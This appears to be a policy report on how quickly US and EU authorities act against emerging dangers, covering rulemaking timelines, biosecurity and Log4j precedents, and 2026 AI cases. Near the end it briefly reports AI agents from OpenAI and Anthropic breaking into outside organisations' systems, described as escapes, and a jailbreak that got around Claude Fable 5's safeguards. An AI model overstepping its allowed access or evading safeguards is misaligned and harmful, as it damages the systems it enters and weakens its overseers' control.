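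### Rules that take effect before anyone comments

An interim final rule binds everyone it covers from the date the agency chooses, and the public can comment on it afterwards. An agency normally needs good cause to skip the usual advance notice, such as an emergency in which waiting would cause harm. Export controls are largely exempt from the notice requirement, so the Bureau of Industry and Security can issue interim rules more easily than most agencies.

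The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted AI chips in other countries' data centres. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), The New York Times had reported on October 29 that US intelligence officials considered a woman close to Huang to be a Chinese asset. BIS scheduled the rule to take effect on November 19, three weeks after that report, with comments due by January 19.

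The rule probably took much longer than three weeks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls it "long-awaited", and BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale reads that wording as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule at all. The scandal may have settled that dispute more than it prompted new work.

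The rule has a legal weakness similar to the Anthropic letter's. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had said providing computing power was not subject to export rules. BIS had also supported the House's remote-access bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. If a court agrees that BIS needed that authority, it could invalidate both the rule and the letter.

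### Ordinary rulemaking, step by step

Most US federal agencies make binding rules through "notice and comment":

1. The agency finds a problem that a statute lets it regulate, or Congress orders it to write a rule. It sometimes publishes an advance notice to gather information.
2. Staff draft the proposal and the analyses that go with it. These can cover costs and benefits, the effect on small businesses and any new paperwork.
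3. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important proposals. Independent agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), were exempt until President Trump extended the review to them in February 2025.
4. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments, often for 30 to 60 days.
5. Staff read the comments, revise the rule and write responses to the significant points.
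6. The White House office reviews the final version.
7. The agency publishes the rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later. Opponents can sue, and Congress can vote to overturn it.

The White House review typically lasts 60 days and can last 120 or more, according to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*. Two typical reviews would therefore fill a four-month window, leaving no time to draft the rule or read comments.

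The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, timed 16 important rules that agencies issued between January 2006 and May 2008. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) found that the rules took an average of about four years from start to finish; the shortest took about one year and the longest nearly 14. GAO warned that the sample was not representative. It had to use case studies because agencies kept so little data on how long their rules took.

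The averages for individual agencies are even less reliable, because each covers only four rules. Towns (2009), a letter from the congressman who chaired the House oversight committee, gives averages of about one year at the SEC, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. One of the four FDA rules took about 13 years, nearly half of the combined total for the four, while the other three averaged about five.

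Other counts are shorter. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) describes a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that economically significant rules took about two and a half years from their first appearance on the government's published agenda, and more than four years if they began with an advance notice. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months, though the four rules from the workplace safety agency took an average of ten years. A few very slow rules raise a median less than they raise an average.

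### Whether rulemaking has seized up

In 1992 the legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued that American rulemaking had "ossified". He wrote that courts, presidents and Congress had each demanded more analysis, so agencies spent years preparing for lawsuits and increasingly avoided making rules. His evidence came mostly from contested health, safety and environmental rules.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim in articles published in 2010 and 2012 by counting and timing large numbers of federal rules, including those the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990. They found that agencies could still issue many rules fairly quickly, with little sign that added procedures had slowed them much.

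Both could be right, because they measured different things. The Yackees' large samples included many routine rules. Counting only finished rules leaves out those that an agency abandoned or was afraid to start, which were a large part of McGarity's complaint. Measuring from the proposal also leaves out earlier work, such as the roughly 25 months CISA took to propose its cyber incident reporting rule after Congress ordered one. McGarity's examples can't show how common such trouble was, since he chose rules that people had fought over.

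A rule restricting advanced AI models would probably resemble McGarity's cases, because it would be new, expensive for powerful companies and likely to end up in court. A narrow technical rule, such as a standard form for reporting incidents, might go much faster. The dispute hardly matters in an emergency, because even Cato's 13-month median is more than three times as long as a four-month window. It matters more when judging whether an agency could replace a temporary order with a permanent rule before the order expired.

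### Legislation in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models about five years and three months later.

| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the act | 0 |
| August 2024 | The act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 51 |
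| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first requests for information | 64 |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images applies | 67 |
| December 2027 | The first postponed duties for "high-risk" systems begin | 79 |
| August 2028 | The remaining postponed duties begin | 87 |

The EU responded to general-purpose models faster than the 63 months from proposal to enforcement powers suggest, because the original proposal contained no rules for them. ChatGPT made them a political priority after it appeared in November 2022, 44 months before the powers began. The law also deliberately gave companies and regulators the last 24 months to prepare. The first duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect days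 earlier gave companies at least 16 more months.

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It quickly used its lightest power, requesting information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to August 24, 22 days after the powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding. One set covered safety, security and outside testing, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

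In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Their replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. When that report appeared, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for 124 days and had used them in these two cases only to ask questions.

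The two cases could also test what the act covers. It exempts some research before a model goes on sale, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether it covers what the agents did. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Some legal experts think the act covers only models already on the market. If they are right, the EU couldn't use the act against a dangerous model before its release.

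Congress has not passed a comparable law. The FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers that train the largest models, reached the House on July 23, 2026. One of its sponsors published a summary of changes 119 days later, on November 19, without the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

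### An order is not yet an action

An order reduces a danger only when someone carries it out. The November chip rule, for example, depends largely on exporters and foreign data centres finding out who owns the companies that rent their computers. The EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images began on December 2, while the Commission was still consulting on how to interpret it. That day the Commission questioned app stores, Google Search and Meta about services that make such images, but under an older law, the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

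The best measurement of this gap comes from *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), which examined two executive orders and a statute from 2019 and 2020 on how US agencies should support and use AI. The researchers listed 45 requirements, then searched public documents in October and November 2022 for evidence that agencies had met them. They could verify fewer than 40%, or at most 17. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had not done so, and roughly half had published no list of their own uses of AI.

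An agency may have met an unverified requirement, since it can do something without publishing it. But many of these requirements were to publish something, and failing to find a public document is fairly strong evidence that the agency didn't meet one of those. Lawrence and colleagues blame vague instructions, weak leadership and a shortage of expert staff. They also cite an analysis of 22,000 regulations, which found that vacant posts and heavy workloads held back presidents' priority rules, so procedure is only part of the reason rules are slow.

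Later audits are more encouraging. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) checked whether 266 agencies had appointed chief AI officers and published plans by October 20, 2024, and found significantly better compliance than with earlier requirements. According to a second-hand summary on Longterm Wiki, a GAO audit found that agencies had met all 13 of the AI requirements it selected from those due by March 2024. Several of the 13 involved setting up councils or issuing guidance, which is easier than changing how agencies work. The requirements came from Biden's October 2023 order, which lasted only 15 months.

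None of these audits covered an emergency. Agencies would probably comply better with an urgent order that has the president's attention than with a requirement to publish an inventory. Even so, whoever issues an order should name the person responsible for carrying it out and set a date to check whether the danger has fallen. If an agency tells 100 power companies to disconnect a vulnerable system, it needs to know by the second day how many have done it.

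### Speed, durability and abuse

Measures that officials can impose quickly are also easy to drop. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era control on exports of chips and models, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so it remained formally in place but unenforced for 18 months. Easy reversal is useful when a warning turns out to be false, but it is a weakness when a danger outlasts a government's interest in it, or when companies won't spend money complying with a rule that may soon disappear.

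Powers that agencies can use quickly are also easier to abuse. Anthropic said the flaw behind the June letter was minor and that other companies' models had similar ones. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's side, saying that a trusted partner had shown a serious danger and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The letter gave no reasons, so outsiders couldn't judge which account was right. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy in private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

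Suspicion was reasonable because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February it had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge in California found that the label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

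Courts can take longer to rule on a restriction than the restriction lasts. The California ruling came about six months after the designation, and the export order ended before any judge had ruled on it. A government could restrict a company for two or three weeks at a time and rarely have to defend itself in court. Very short measures therefore need safeguards built into the process, such as a written reason, approval by a second official and a quick way to object.

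Consultation can be quick too. A comment period lasts weeks, but officials could have learned from a phone call to Anthropic that a ban on foreigners would also cut off Americans. They would also have learned that the ban could keep some of the company's own researchers from fixing the problem, as Rozenshtein warns. Longer reviews can change a rule as well as delay it. The White House review led to changes in 10 of the 12 rules GAO checked, though GAO didn't establish that the changes were improvements.

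The June letter applied "until further notice". A sunset clause, which makes a measure expire on a fixed date, could instead end an order after 14 days unless Commerce published its reasons and a second official agreed to renew it. If the danger continued, an interim rule could take over for a year or two while the agency wrote a permanent one.

The dates have to match how long the next step takes. If an interim rule expired after one year and its replacement took the four years that GAO measured, no rule would be in force for three years. Renewals can also become automatic, as with the national emergency over Iran, which presidents have extended every year since 1979. Congress could avoid both problems by passing a law that specifies when officials may restrict a model, what evidence they need and how a developer can appeal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a power to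 block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism, days before his company received the letter.

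## How quickly agencies acted on earlier dual-use technologies

Governments had to respond to dangerous uses of new technology long before AI, and some of those responses are dated precisely enough to show how long they took. Three of the four cases below come from biology: combining genes from different species, making a deadly bird flu easier to catch, and selling made-to-order DNA by post. The fourth is a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of programs use to keep logs.

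The times in the table start at the first public warning, because the first private sign is hard to date in most of these cases. "First official action" means a federal agency's first formal step, even if it did not improve safety. A binding rule is one that someone must follow, even if only as a condition of federal funding.

| Case | First public warning | First official action | First binding rule |
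|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (genes combined from different species) | September 21, 1973: a letter in *Science* | 381 days: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, sets up an advisory committee | 2.8 years: research guidelines |
| H5N1 flu that spreads between mammals | September 2011: a conference talk | About 100 days: officials ask journals to withhold details | About 200 days: agencies must review their own projects. 3.1 years: a halt to new funding |
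| Mail-order DNA | June 14, 2006: a newspaper's test purchase | 3.5 years: draft guidance for suppliers | 17.9 years: a purchasing rule for federally funded laboratories |
| Log4j | December 9, 2021: public disclosure | 1 day: CISA lists the flaw | 1 day: the listing sets a deadline for federal agencies |

### Recombinant DNA

In the summer of 1973, researchers at a conference learned that colleagues could now join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Most of those present voted to issue a warning. The conference's chairs, Singer and Soll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences that some of these hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and suggested a committee to study the problem. *Science* published the letter that September.

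Checking the warning took another 308 days. In July 1974 the academy's committee, which included Berg and Baltimore, called on scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off certain experiments. It also asked NIH's director to set up an advisory committee, which he did 73 days later.

Deciding and acting took the remaining 625 days, or 62% of the total. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their containment to the risk, but that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. NIH's committee then spent more than a year turning that agreement into detailed rules. It argued over three versions and received many critical letters, most calling the draft too lax. The guidelines took effect on June 23, 1976, the day NIH (1976) announced them, and were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

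The delay probably did little harm, because scientists had already reduced the danger through a voluntary halt, which researchers respected as far as anyone knows. This first effective action came from outside government, 308 days after the warning, and gave officials time to deliberate.

Compliance with the NIH guidelines was good but imperfect. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted using a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The guidelines also had a large gap because they applied only to research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). In July 1976, two senators urged President Ford to make sure everyone followed them. Congress considered several bills over the next two years but passed none.

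It is hard to say how much danger the guidelines removed, because the precautions may have worked or the danger may have been small all along. Seven years after NIH issued them, Talbot still described the risks as hypothetical in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), and by then NIH had relaxed the rules several times.

The guidelines did leave a useful reporting system. Under the current version, institutions have 30 days to report significant problems but must immediately report even a potential exposure in a high-containment laboratory (NIH, 2026). This requirement covers near misses, which California's AI law mostly leaves out. In August 2026, NIH proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards. The original framework had by then lasted nearly 50 years (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

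### Flu that spreads between mammals

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from person to person. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that he had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, had produced similar results with a hybrid virus. NIH had helped pay for both projects, so nobody had to find the right agency.

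Officials acted fairly quickly at first. On December 20, they followed a federal biosecurity board's advice and asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work, later extended to a year. But the board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised versions of the papers, and the journals had published both by the end of June, so the officials' request delayed publication by a few months.

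That March, the White House issued a binding rule telling agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The first broad halt came much later, in October 2014, when the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. By then, staff at federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. NIH's director later said the halt had stopped 21 projects and the agency had allowed ten of them to resume.

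The halt ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. That review was narrow, and only a handful of projects went through it in its first five years. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function work and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the policy.

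The suspension moved much faster than the replacement. Within 44 days NIH had issued a notice on terminating or suspending existing projects. The new policy took 441 days, which was 321 days late. The policy that the United States Government (2026) finally adopted on July 20 includes:

- A ban on federal funding for work that makes a pathogen more harmful, transmissible or resistant to treatment, if it could seriously damage society.
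- Review by an independent body of projects that might cross that line, within 90 days where practicable, or 30 in urgent cases.
- A duty on researchers to stop at once if their work may have crossed the line, and to tell the funding agency within 24 hours.
- Penalties that include up to five years without federal life-science funding.

The 24-hour duty is a good pre-agreed trigger because a researcher doesn't need permission to stop. But it relies on the researcher to recognise and admit the problem.

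The response was still incomplete after this policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers that flagged projects would stay paused until NIH set its own requirements. Agencies had until October 18 to create the review body and November 17 to publish guidance. It is unclear whether they met either date. A harmless project that NIH flagged by mistake in mid-2025 could therefore have waited well over a year for clearance.

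Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such research, welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he reads it as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If he is right, a ban on funding them came almost 15 years after the Malta talk. The American Society for Microbiology thinks the ban goes too far. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society says the government should invest in safer facilities and training, because stopping this research could weaken the response to future outbreaks.

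Nobody has shown that the danger fell. The 2014 halt affected funding, stopping 21 projects, but researchers abroad or with private money could carry on. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all such work in the United States would require a new statute. The two senators complained about much the same gap in 1976.

### Mail-order DNA

In June 2006 the Guardian reported that it had bought a piece of smallpox DNA from a supplier, which posted it to a home in London. The piece was 78 letters long, out of roughly 186,000 in the virus's genome, and the newspaper had altered it to make it harmless. The purchase showed that a supplier would send out smallpox DNA without checking what it was or who wanted it, though not that an amateur could build the virus.

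Agencies took longest to move from checking to deciding. Federal biosecurity advisers recommended screening standards that December, but the health department didn't publish draft guidance until November 2009, and it published the final version in October 2010. The guidance asked suppliers to verify customers and compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms. It was voluntary, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) explains, and suppliers turned it into industry standards.

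A binding rule followed in April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the rule, which requires laboratories with federal life-science funding to buy DNA, and machines that make it, only from companies that follow the framework. The rule applied to the laboratories because the government could attach conditions to their grants.

President Trump's May 2025 order also gave officials 90 days, until August 3, 2025, to revise or replace this framework. In September 2026, the official web page still listed a replacement as forthcoming. Congress's researchers could not establish in July 2026 whether anyone had replaced the framework, according to Legis1. Legis1 wrongly credits the order to President Biden.

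On November 13, 2026, NIH issued a notice with dates for a new policy. Federally funded laboratories must buy DNA from approved suppliers by July 13, 2027, and the machines that make it by October 11, 2027, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*. The July deadline falls 21 years after the Guardian's report. NIH's earlier screening rule stays in force until the new requirements take effect. Laboratories might understandably not know that, since the 2026 history of these policies says the May 2025 order had "countermanded" the funding requirements.

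The best evidence on whether the danger fell is discouraging. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Seventeen years of voluntary effort had led many suppliers to screen their orders, but that screening didn't stop a buyer who used simple tricks. The test came before the binding rule, so it can't show whether that rule helped.

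The rule still doesn't cover customers without federal funding. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group ARI urges Congress to give agencies clearer authority over these customers. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an *Open Letter* (2026) published by GEN.

### Log4j

The Log4j flaw let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba noticed it and privately told Log4j's developers on November 24, 2021. Security Boulevard's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive on Log4j* (2021) dates the first public disclosure to December 9.

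CISA completed the remaining steps in a day. Vumetric's *CISA orders federal agencies to patch Log4Shell by December 24th* (2021) reports that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited flaws on December 10, when working exploits appeared online. Under a directive CISA had issued the month before, federal civilian agencies had to fix each flaw in the catalogue by a deadline, which for this one was December 24.

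That order turned out to be too simple, because Log4j was built into many other products and each product's maker had to release its own update. On December 17 CISA therefore issued a second order, *Emergency Directive 22-02 Mitigate Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021). Agencies had until 5pm on December 23 to find every affected system that accepted data from the internet, then update it, protect it in another way or disconnect it. They also had to assume that attackers had already got in, and look for signs of them. They had to report what they had found and done by December 28.

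The emergency directive brought the deadline forward by only one day, but it gave agencies much clearer instructions. The deadline still fell two weeks after disclosure, while attackers had needed about a day. This was extremely fast for government, but an agency that used all the time allowed could still have lost its data.

CISA closed the directive on April 8, 2022, 120 days after disclosure, and moved the remaining work to its standing directive. Not every agency had complied. CISA and the FBI later revealed that Iranian government hackers had entered a federal civilian agency's network as early as February 2022, about two months after the deadline, through a server that still had the flaw.

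In July 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reported that it knew of no significant Log4j attacks on critical infrastructure, but it expected vulnerable copies of the software to remain in use for a decade or longer. CISA's orders can't fully explain the lack of known significant attacks, since they didn't apply to private companies, the military or the intelligence agencies.

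### What explains the contrast

Existing legal authority helps explain why CISA could act in a day. Congress had already created the power to issue emergency directives, and CISA's director held it. But NIH controlled its own grants throughout the 1,006 days it took to produce binding guidelines, and the government could have attached a screening condition to grants in 2006, as it did in 2024. Authority seems to have been necessary for a binding rule, but it didn't guarantee a quick one. It more clearly affected whom the rules covered, which is why private laboratories weren't bound by them for 50 years.

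Whether a particular agency or official was clearly responsible fits the response times somewhat better. Patching federal systems was plainly CISA's job, and the scientists in 1974 addressed their request to a particular official. Mail-order DNA involved health, trade and law enforcement but clearly belonged to none of them, and the health department ended up writing advice for companies it didn't regulate. The flu case complicates this explanation because NIH was the natural agency to act, but it had funded the disputed experiments and had an interest in defending them. An agency that promotes an activity may be a poor choice to restrict it.

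Visible harm also made a difference. Attacks on Log4j left no doubt that the danger was real, and the flu funding halt followed accidents that embarrassed the government. Yet NIH wrote its 1976 guidelines without any known injuries. It may have been easier to act on a hypothetical danger because the warning came from the scientists whose work the rules would restrict. AI developers have sometimes warned about their own work too, but they have more money at stake than those scientists did.

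Expense and reversibility do not fully explain how quickly agencies acted. Updating software is easy to justify and usually easy to undo, although one cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4j, roughly 16 years of full-time work for one person. NIH could loosen its guidelines as evidence came in, and did. DNA screening is also fairly cheap and easy to reverse, but it took the longest by far.

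None of the four explanations alone puts the cases in the right order. Log4j was the only case with clear authority, an undisputed owner, visible harm and an action that few people opposed. CISA had also settled the procedure a month earlier, so on December 10 officials only had to decide whether the flaw belonged on the list. That preparation is probably the most important difference, but with only one fast case, its effect can't be separated from those of the other differences.

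The flu case is a better-controlled comparison because it involved the same agencies and funding powers throughout. After the 2025 order, NIH needed at most 44 days to start suspending projects, while the replacement policy took ten times as long. An official can stop a grant with one decision, but a lasting rule needs a definition that thousands of laboratories can apply, and several agencies have to agree on it. The 44 days do not include the years it took to persuade a president to sign the order.

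### How far the comparison can be trusted

These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't establish a general rule. All four are American, and three concern biology, where the government pays for much of the research and can attach conditions to its money. It can't do this with most AI developers. The results also depend on the starting date. Binding guidelines on recombinant DNA came 1,006 days after the first letter but 698 days after the second. CISA's response time rises from one day to 16 if counted from Alibaba's private report.

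Failures are also easier to study than successes. When an official resolves a warning quickly, there may be no inquiry, no newspaper story and no reason for anyone to record how long it took. The FBI's Phoenix memo has a detailed history only because the September 11 attacks followed two months later. Agencies may therefore respond quickly more often than famous cases suggest. Finding out would require a random sample of all the warnings an agency received, including those after which no harm followed.

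### The year 2000 problem

Governments knew the exact deadline for fixing the year 2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900 and produce wrong dates or payments, or shut down. Computer specialists had warned about this for decades before the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager brought it to wider attention in 1993. President Clinton didn't create a council to coordinate the national effort until February 1998, less than two years before the deadline.

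The fixed date then made the work much easier to manage because agencies could plan backwards from it. The White House budget office also published regular reports on which agencies were behind. By mid-December 1999, agencies reported that almost all their most important systems were ready. There were few serious failures at the New Year, though one disrupted the processing of images from American spy satellites for several days.

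People still disagree whether the effort was worth its cost, which estimates put at around $100 billion in the United States alone. Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin point out that countries and small businesses that did little also had few problems. Defenders reply that latecomers depended less on old computers and could install repairs that others had already paid for. Staff who set computer clocks forward before 2000 found real faults in important systems, so repairing those systems made sense. Those faults don't justify checking every minor system as thoroughly, and we can't tell from the quiet New Year how much of the work was unnecessary.

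## How quickly governments acted on AI warnings, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the year 2000 problem, AI warnings since 2023 have not come with a date, and governments have taken anywhere from less than a day to several months to respond. The table below gives response times for the main cases of 2026. "Unknown" means there is no firm public date to measure from. A binding act is an order that a developer must obey.

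| Case | First sign to official knowledge | Official knowledge to first official step | First binding act on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills | Unknown | Unknown, but officials briefed bank chiefs on April 7 | None known |
| Claude Fable 5's safeguards | Probably two days or less | Less than a day | Less than a day |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | At most 10 days | Unknown | None known by early December |
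| Agents on the Education Department's site | 100 days | Unknown | None known by early December |
| Agents on Census Bureau and SEC sites | Unknown | Unknown | None known by early December |

### From ChatGPT to the 2023 order

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but a product launch wasn't much of a warning by itself. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave a clearer one on March 22, 2023, in an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made developers report on their most powerful models, on October 30, 2023, 222 days after the letter and 334 days after ChatGPT's release.

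On July 21, 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments on safety testing and security from seven companies, 101 days before it imposed duties by executive order.

Britain moved at about the same pace but created an institution, the AI Safety Institute (now UK AISI), which it launched on November 2, 2023, 337 days after ChatGPT's release. The institute had no power over developers, but it survived a change of government in 2024. The American order gave the government some power over developers, but President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it.

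### Mythos Preview and the bank chiefs

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release. On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's leaders to the Treasury to make sure banks knew of the danger and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports.

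This was quick, partly because many of the executives happened to be in Washington already for another event. The officials also chose the easiest kind of action, which was to advise a small group of people who had strong reasons to listen. It is unclear when Anthropic first told the government what the model could do, and therefore how long the warning took to reach Bessent.

Less is known about other bodies. UK AISI tested the model that April, and its role does not extend beyond testing. It is unclear what CISA did in the first weeks, or when British financial regulators first raised the model with banks.

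For CISA, the firm dates come from the White House's executive order of June 2, which Trump signed 56 days after the bank meeting. The order set deadlines for several agencies:

| Task | Deadline | Days after April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| CISA issues directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems | July 2 | 86 |
| The Treasury forms a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | July 2 | 86 |
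| Agencies create classified tests of cyber ability and a voluntary framework for access to new models | August 1 | 116 |

These deadlines look late against the four-month window used earlier. If an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview 120 days after April 7, it would have arrived on August 5, four days after the tests were due. Organisations that took 55 days to fix a flaw would have needed their instructions by June 11 to finish by then, three weeks before CISA's deadline. It is unclear whether every agency met its deadline.

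The last week or two of the 56 days went on a political argument, which faster paperwork would not have shortened. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had a nearly identical order ready in late May and had invited AI executives to watch Trump sign it. It cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, lobbied against the order overnight. The main change in the June version was to cut the government's period of early access from a maximum of 90 days to 30.

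### Why Fable 5 went offline

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, to the public. Less than three months earlier, the company had held that no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The classified tests the order called for weren't due for another 53 days.

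A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government about the launch several times beforehand and that nobody objected. The government and UK AISI had both helped test Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way around some of those safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives most of the times below, all in US Eastern time. The exact time of the letter comes from Anthropic.

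| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about the jailbreak |
| Thursday evening and Friday morning | At least five other companies also call officials |
| Friday, June 12, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1pm | They give Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 down |
| 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the export-control letter |
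| About 10pm | Users lose access |

A report from an outside company became a binding order in less than a day, and the order took effect less than five hours later. The US government caused the suspension, but Anthropic made the final decision to switch the models off for everyone. No other government is known to have taken part. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that British and French politicians complained afterwards, and that one British MP said hospitals had been using the model.

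Amazon may not have come forward on its own. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked the company for its view of the new model. If so, this was closer to a government test run by a contractor than to a tip-off, which changes what "first sign" means. Amazon declined to discuss it.

The order may also have been less sudden than it looks. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, relaying the Washington Post, suggests that officials may have had the order ready before Fable 5 came out. If so, they had made part of the decision earlier, and the single day was only the time they took to find a reason to use it. CISA also responded to the Log4j flaw in one day because it had prepared, but it had published its procedure beforehand.

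### Whether the Fable warning was a false alarm

Officials checked Amazon's report with the NSA before they acted and felt they had "proof", a White House official says in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but didn't agree to withdraw the model. Unnamed sources told Semafor, which Nolan cites, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the jailbreak. That would have justified much of the hurry, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned it.

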